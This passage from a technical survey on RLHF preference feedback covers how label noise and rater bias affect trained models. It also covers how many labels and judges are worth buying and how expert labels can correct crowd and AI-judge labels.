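The clearest results come from Gao and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a small language model with DPO on two tasks, summarising posts and answering requests helpfully. A much larger reward model served as the ideal oracle. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, then measured the win rate, which is how often the oracle scored the trained model's output higher than the original model's. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model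 at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

This steepening fits the theory, in which the noise floor on regret grows as 1/(1 − 2η). The floor is 1.7 times its noise-free value at 20% noise, 2.5 times at 30% and 10 times at 45%. The fit is only qualitative, because win rate and regret are different measures and the floor describes the worst case.

The same results give a rough idea of how much adding raters could help. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. On Gao and colleagues' curve, that improvement raises the win rate by less than 10 points. If each rater is wrong 45% of the time, the majority of nine is wrong 38% of the time. This is a smaller reduction in noise, but it could raise the win rate more because it falls on the steep part of the curve.

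Gao and colleagues also found that it hardly mattered whether wrong labels came from random flips or from a fixed random error in the judge's score for each output. Fixed errors count as corruption in the theory, but these were independent from one output to the next, so they largely cancelled over thousands of prompts. No judge systematically favoured a feature such as length, so the experiment doesn't show what a shared bias would do.

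Flipping labels at random is still a standard way to simulate bad feedback. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the two labels in a fixed, randomly chosen share of pairs, and describes this as a model of noisy, subjective or contradictory annotation. Random flipping models the noise reasonably well, but it can't represent a taste that most raters share.

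*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) is closer to that case because its flips depend on the pair of answers, including their length. Models trained with DPO and with SimPO, a related method, got worse quickly as flips became more common. Performance declined less with methods designed for noisy labels, and least with a new method that learns which pairs are likely to have flipped labels. Real raters are a harder test because the developer isn't told which features drive their mistakes.

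In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels disagreed with 25% of them in one dataset and 20% in another. Reversing those labels before DPO training produced a better model in both cases. This is some evidence that the reversed labels were more often wrong than right. But if the reward model had learned a bias from most raters, this method would reverse the labels of those who didn't share it.

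Goel and colleagues come closest to measuring how shared errors between teacher and student affect training. They trained larger language models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the teachers), using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The student improved less when the two had made similar mistakes beforehand. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Each student had only one teacher, so the experiment doesn't show what a second or third would add.

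The training method in *Judging the Judges* (2026), RaRE, scores outputs with a panel of language models and includes the spread of their scores in the training signal. This tests a way of using disagreement between the judges, but not how performance changes as the panel grows.

None of these experiments directly tests the predicted 1/√M gain and plateau. The steep losses at high noise fit the predicted gain, and the small advantage of large AI panels over good single judges fits the plateau. But the evidence for the plateau concerns only label accuracy, and none of these studies varied only the number of judges and measured the effect on a trained model.

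The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, is suitable for a small test. It has four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers. *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen label per comparison to imitate ordinary RLHF. Someone could train on one, two and four labels per comparison and measure the results against judgments from outside the panel. Four labels should cut the noise part of the shortfall by a factor of 2 if errors are independent, and by a factor of about 1.45 if their correlation is 0.3. Distinguishing these two cases would take many training runs, and a panel of four is probably too small to show a plateau.

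## Planning a feedback collection with the bounds

Until someone runs such a test, anyone planning a collection has to work from the bounds and from measured error rates. The bounds are proven, but turning them into a number of labels requires guessing the size of the raters' shared bias and the difficulty of the problem, so the number is only as accurate as those guesses.

### When to stop adding labels

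For a fixed bias of ε that all raters share, the earlier crossover came at about 1/ε² labels in total, leaving out the number of answers. With d answers, the noise term equals the total corruption when

√(dK/M) = εK, or KM = d/ε².

A project can use about d/ε² total labels as a stopping point, because further labels from the same pool mostly make the learner more confident in a biased answer. This rule is an inference from two lower bounds that Shi and colleagues prove. The bounds limit what any algorithm can guarantee, but a particular algorithm may stop improving earlier or later.

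In the ten-answer example with a shared bias of two percentage points, the rule gives 10/0.0004 = 25,000 labels, but the constants from the proofs give far fewer. The noise floor for ten answers is 0.143·√(10K/M), or 0.452·√(K/M), and the two-answer corruption floor is εK/2, or 0.01K. The two floors are equal when √(KM) = 45.2, which is about 2,000 labels. These could come from one rater over 2,000 episodes or from 20 raters over 100. With the other defensible constants (a corruption floor for all ten answers, a sharper KL divergence), the floors are equal somewhere between about 600 and 4,000 labels.

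A cruder calculation is probably more useful for planning. With n labels on an answer, the standard error of its win rate is about 0.5/√n, which falls to 0.02 at n = 625. Ten answers then need 6,250 labels before noise is as small as the bias. In general this is d/(4ε²):

| Answers (d) | Bias of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,000 | 6,250 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 250,000 | 62,500 | 10,000 |
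| 1,000 | 2.5 million | 625,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling the number of answers doubles the useful number of labels, and halving the bias quadruples it. Reducing the bias, for instance by rewriting misleading instructions, therefore also makes it worthwhile to buy more labels.

The rule d/ε² still holds when many answers share d features. The noise term is then d√(K/M), and the best methods for steady errors lose about √d·εK. Setting these two terms equal gives d/ε².

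Real reward models, however, have no agreed value of d. A reward model built on a language model may have thousands of features in its last layer, many of them nearly redundant, and training usually changes the features. With a bias of two points, the cruder formula gives 62,500 labels if d is 100 and 2.5 million if d is 4,000, so the formula can't be used to decide how many to buy.

A developer can use a learning curve to plan without knowing d. Suppose the trained model's shortfall with n labels is a + b/√n, where a comes from shared bias and b/√n from noise. With a quarter of the labels, the shortfall is a + 2b/√n. The difference, b/√n, equals the gain from unlimited further labels from the same raters. If the model trained on all the labels is only slightly better than the one trained on a quarter of them, there is little reason to collect more from those raters. This is a rule of thumb,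 since real learning curves may not follow 1/√n. The comparison also has to use trusted judges, because ordinary raters share the bias. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in win rate at three standard errors takes about 1,800 trusted comparisons for each model.

### More labels per comparison or more comparisons

In the simple model, labelling one comparison ten times is as useful as labelling ten comparisons once, but this no longer holds when prompts differ.

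Suppose a developer wants to know how often one model beats another across all prompts. The true win rate averages about 50% but varies between prompts with a standard deviation τ of 0.2. If the developer collects B labels, M on each comparison, the variance of the estimate is

(τ²M + v)/B,

where v is the average variance of a single label on a given prompt, here 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 1.6 points with one label per comparison, 2.0 with five and 2.5 with ten. Repeated labels measure the same few prompts more precisely and leave out the rest.

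Repeats make sense when the comparison itself is expensive. If producing a new pair of outputs costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per pair is √(cv)/τ, or about 2.3√c here. Two short answers from a language model might cost a tenth of a label, and one label per pair is then best. Two long runs of an agent that uses tools might cost as much as four labels, which makes four or five labels per pair worthwhile. (New runs also show the learner how its surroundings respond, which extra labels can't.)

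In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a related result about testing which of two classifiers is more accurate with a budget of noisy labels, where repeated labels on an item are merged by majority vote. If the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. Three labels per item raise the expected signal from each item by a factor of at most 1.5, while three times as many items improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3, about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for any budget, and found no exception in nearly five billion numerical settings. The result can fail if unlabelled items are expensive, if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if voting improves the labels mainly where that helps the better one.

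Majority voting causes part of the loss. When annotators are almost evenly split, three labels merged into a majority vote carry only as much information as 1.5² = 2.25 separate labels, because a 2–1 vote counts the same as a 3–0 vote. A developer who collects repeated labels should therefore keep all of them. Dorner and Hardt report that Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that fitting every label separately beats majority voting when the statistical model is right, but that voting is more robust when the model is wrong.

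For training, the evidence on repeated labels is older and mixed. After services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk made cheap labels easy to buy, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied when to buy a second label for the same item. Their 2008 paper, *Get Another Label?*, concluded that selective relabelling can bring substantial benefits at certain combinations of label quality and cost. Dorner and Hardt's survey limits this benefit to very noisy labels and certain decision-tree learners. It also cites a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise, labelling more items once each worked better than labelling fewer items repeatedly.

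Newer results mostly favour spreading labels across more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations labelled for emotion and measured how much each extra vote on an item improves a prediction of the panel's votes. On one collection, IEMOCAP, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats and the next by 0.221. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. Emotion labels aren't preferences between outputs, but extra votes are likely to have similarly diminishing value wherever raters partly agree.

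Which comparisons the developer adds also matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) trained a small language model on film reviews with 175 comparisons. Choosing the prompts from a pool of 1,000 by a statistical design criterion gave consistently higher reward than the benchmark selection at the same drift from the original model. Choosing which responses to compare on a given prompt also helped. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of annotator as part of the same design problem. They warn that many design criteria rely on local approximations to the reward model, which nobody has fully tested for deep networks.

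Some overlap between raters is still worth paying for, because a developer can't compare them directly without it. If 20 raters all label the same 100 comparisons, the agreement rate between any two raters has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is enough to separate careful raters from careless ones. This uses 2,000 labels, or 5% of a project with 40,000. In the earlier panel, where half the raters flipped 10% of their labels and the other half flipped 40%, knowing which raters were careful helped as much as collecting about a third more labels. A reasonable default is therefore to have all raters label one shared set, collect a single label for every other comparison, and store the rater's identity with each label.

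### Which source to add

Kohli's nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.44 on preferences, which makes them worth 1.99 independent judges. The value of a tenth depends almost entirely on how its errors relate to those of the other nine. The table assumes that the tenth judge's errors are as large as the others':

| Tenth judge | Effective number, equal weights | Effective number, best weights |
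|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.44 with the others | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| Independent | 2.40 | 2.99 |

A similar judge adds 0.03 of a vote, while an independent one adds a full vote. Even an independent judge with twice the error variance would add half a vote. Equal weighting, though, loses more than half of the independent judge's contribution, so a developer who adds a different kind of source should also give it more weight. Estimating the best weights requires some trusted labels.

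Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this kind of choice on four sets of items, three about the relation between sentences and one about toxic comments. On the three sentence tasks, all 32 judges together had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They then built panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25–56%. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and the replacements between 15th and 32nd, but dropping a top judge did little harm because the strongest judges were partly redundant.

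The accuracy gains are small, and diversity isn't a reliable goal by itself. Li and colleagues construct an example in which a panel's diversity rises by 14% but its squared error also rises, by 25%. A developer should therefore check any swap against trusted labels instead of maximising a diversity score.

An annotator's accuracy on a public benchmark can also be misleading. *AIR* (2025) compared two AI annotators for preference data: a specialised reward model that scored 94.3 on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench, and a general language model that scored 84.0. Models trained on the general model's labels did 1.4 points better on average. In the same study, having one model score each answer directly worked better than more elaborate schemes for prompting and combining scores.

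### What trusted labels buy

A gold label comes from a judge whose preferences the developer accepts as the standard, such as a panel of doctors for medical advice. Only gold labels can expose a bias that all other sources share, and detecting a small bias takes many of them. Detecting a bias of two percentage points at three standard errors takes about 5,600 gold labels for one answer, and about 56,000 for ten answers tested separately.

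The developer needs fewer gold labels if they can guess what form the bias takes. Suppose raters overrate every long answer by the same two points. The developer then has only one number to estimate, and 5,600 gold labels spread over thousands of long answers are enough to detect it. The ordinary labels can supply everything else. This saving depends on the bias being the same for all long answers.

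Gold labels also correct evaluations by AI judges, through a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose an AI judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new model on 66% of them. On another 400 prompts, experts give labels too. There the judge prefers the new model 65% of the time and the experts do so 57% of the time, so the judge is eight points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 58%. In symbols, the estimate is

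(average of the judge's labels on the large set) + (average of expert label − judge label on the small set).

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this stays unbiased however biased the judge is. Multiplying the judge's labels by a constant λ in both averages can also reduce the judge's influence when its labels are poor. In the example, if the judge and the experts agree on 80% of the small set, the best λ gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Matching that precision with experts alone would take about 600 expert labels instead of 400.

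The possible saving has a ceiling. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for binary labels no unbiased method can multiply the value of the gold labels by more than

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the gold labels. The ceiling holds even with unlimited AI labels. If the judge's agreement with the gold standard is at least one half but no higher than the score of the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the gold labels.

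An example shows where the factor of two comes from. A model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time, and the judge is wrong on 10% of the answers. A judge that approved everything would have that error rate and provide no information. The most useful judge with the same error rate catches all the bad answers but also rejects an equal number of good ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the gold labels are worth 1.8 times as much. As bad answers become rarer, the factor approaches two.

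The limit depends on how accurate the judge is compared with the model it evaluates. For the method with λ, Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to show that the limit is four instead of two when the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model. Such judges exist where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a strong model evaluates a weak one. In tests on multiple-choice questions, the limit calculated from the data was clearly above two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues note that the theorem also applies when a developer uses expert labels to correct those of crowd workers.

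When two models are closely matched, the new model wins about half the time. A decent judge agrees with the experts more often than that, so the factor-two theorem doesn't apply, though the formula still does. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ² is (2A − 1)², where A is its rate of agreement with the experts. The factor is then 1.6 at 80% agreement, 2.0 at 85% and 2.8 at 90%. This fits the result for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where agreement with experts was 85% and the factor came close to two for some models without exceeding it.

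Recent rules of thumb are similar. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that the number of gold labels needed falls by about the share of the labels' variance that the predictions explain, so with a judge that explains 40% of the variance, a study needs about 40% fewer gold labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4. In the paper's simulations, the gain at that threshold is about 1.5 times.

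Correcting a cheap judge's bias can also cost less than using an expensive judge. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which studies how to find the best few items in a list, a cheap judge with a bias correction cost less than a frontier model for the same share of the best items found. The frontier model found all of them for about $0.42, so it was worth its price when the last few mattered.

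All of this concerns measuring averages, such as a model's overall win rate. A reward model has to rank answers correctly for each prompt, and Dorner and colleagues do not prove a corresponding limit for training one.

### Starting from imperfect reward models

A developer can also use a flawed source as a starting point instead of counting its labels as votes. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner with several existing reward models of unknown quality. These might come from another language or a related task, or might be simple formulas such as overlap with an expert's summary. Each reward model has an optimal policy. As the learner collects human labels online, it borrows from whichever candidate policy has the highest estimated value by the human standard. The candidates are these optimal policies and a policy distilled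 from the labels collected so far.

If one of the existing reward models is good, the learner's regret is low from the beginning. Later, the learner relies on the distilled policy, and regret grows only as √T over T rounds, regardless of how many answers are possible. Errors in an existing reward model therefore don't cause a permanent loss, as a biased panel's would, because the learner uses human labels to decide how long to rely on that model. But Huang and colleagues assume that the human labels follow the true reward. If people share a bias, the learner will still learn it.

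The guarantee relies on the penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. Without this penalty, a policy can be almost as good as the best one yet never give the best answer, so its data would be useless for finding that answer. The penalty ensures that high-value policies give the best policy's answers reasonably often, though how often depends heavily on β. Coverage here equals 1 when a policy's data match the best policy exactly and grows as the match worsens. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best, the bound on coverage is about 1.9 when β is 1 but nearly 500 million when β is 0.1, so the guarantee is almost useless when the penalty is light. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 language models to write summaries, using a simpler method that picks the source by its win rate against the current policy, and report that borrowing helped.

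### How developers mix feedback

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human and AI labelling to train open reward models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000–3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. Each pair cost $0.10–0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes, so the total was roughly 100,000 labels for $10,000–70,000. Human effort accounted for only a couple of percent of the final training pool, but the project credits it with most of the improvement.

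The project also found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement. After curation, 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The negligible gain from the uncurated pairs resembles the predicted plateau, but those pairs may also have had uninformative prompts or very noisy labels, so the result doesn't show that shared bias was the cause.

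Other projects leave people out of some stages. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used no human annotators to assemble 1.25 million prompts with reference answers for reinforcement learning. By contrast, Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference paid for several human labels on every comparison, although *ResponseRank* treats one label per comparison as typical of RLHF.

These are mostly open research projects, so commercial developers may divide their spending differently. The theory doesn't imply that one mix is best for everyone, but it suggests that buying 12 million unchecked labels is a poor use of money when a few thousand trusted ones could show what is wrong with them.

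### One budget, spent three ways

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) prices a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. In an example with those prices, a developer has $1,000 to find the best of ten answers, five short and five long. The ideal oracle prefers one short answer to the reference 60% of the time and each of the other nine 50% of the time. Ordinary raters judge the short answers as the oracle does but may overrate all the long ones by the same amount. Experts prefer each answer to the reference with the same probability as the oracle, so their labels are noisy but unbiased.

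The developer considers three plans:

- **Ordinary raters only.** 10,000 labels, or 1,000 per answer. The developer picks the answer with the highest win rate.
- **Experts only.** 1,000 labels, or 100 per answer, with the same way of choosing.
- **Half and half.** 5,000 ordinary labels, or 500 per answer, and 500 expert labels, half on short answers and half on long ones. The developer uses the expert labels only to estimate how much the ordinary raters overrate length, subtracts that from the long answers' win rates, and then picks the highest.

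A normal approximation gives each plan's chance of finding the best answer:

| Ordinary raters overrate long answers by | Ordinary only | Experts only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Nearly 100% | 67% | 93% |
| 5 points | 95% | 67% | 93% |
| 10 points | 17% | 67% | 93% |
| 15 points | Nearly 0% | 67% | 93% |

Ordinary raters are the best feedback to buy as long as their bias is well below the good answer's lead of ten points. When the bias equals the lead, the good answer ties with five long ones, and the developer has a one in six chance of picking it, however much money is available. If the bias is larger still, spending more makes failure more likely. The mixed plan avoids this failure, though its chance of success is a few percentage points lower when the bias is small. A developer who doesn't know the size of the bias should probably choose the mixed plan.

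The best plan changes with the budget. With $100 and a bias of five points, ordinary raters find the best answer about 43% of the time and experts about 23%, because noise is still the main problem. With $10,000, experts almost always find it. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality* found the same pattern when training language models on five classification tasks. Weak labels alone were best up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and high-quality labels alone were best above that. These thresholds depend on the tasks and prices, so they don't carry over to preference data.

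The 93% also depends on the developer correctly guessing that length was the problem. If every answer had its own unpredictable bias, the ordinary labels would be useless for choosing between answers. The mixed plan would then have only 50 useful labels per answer, all from experts, and would find the best answer about 48% of the time, compared with 67% for experts alone. A developer should therefore have some evidence of what the raters get wrong before choosing the mixed plan, for example from a small pilot in which experts and ordinary raters label the same comparisons.
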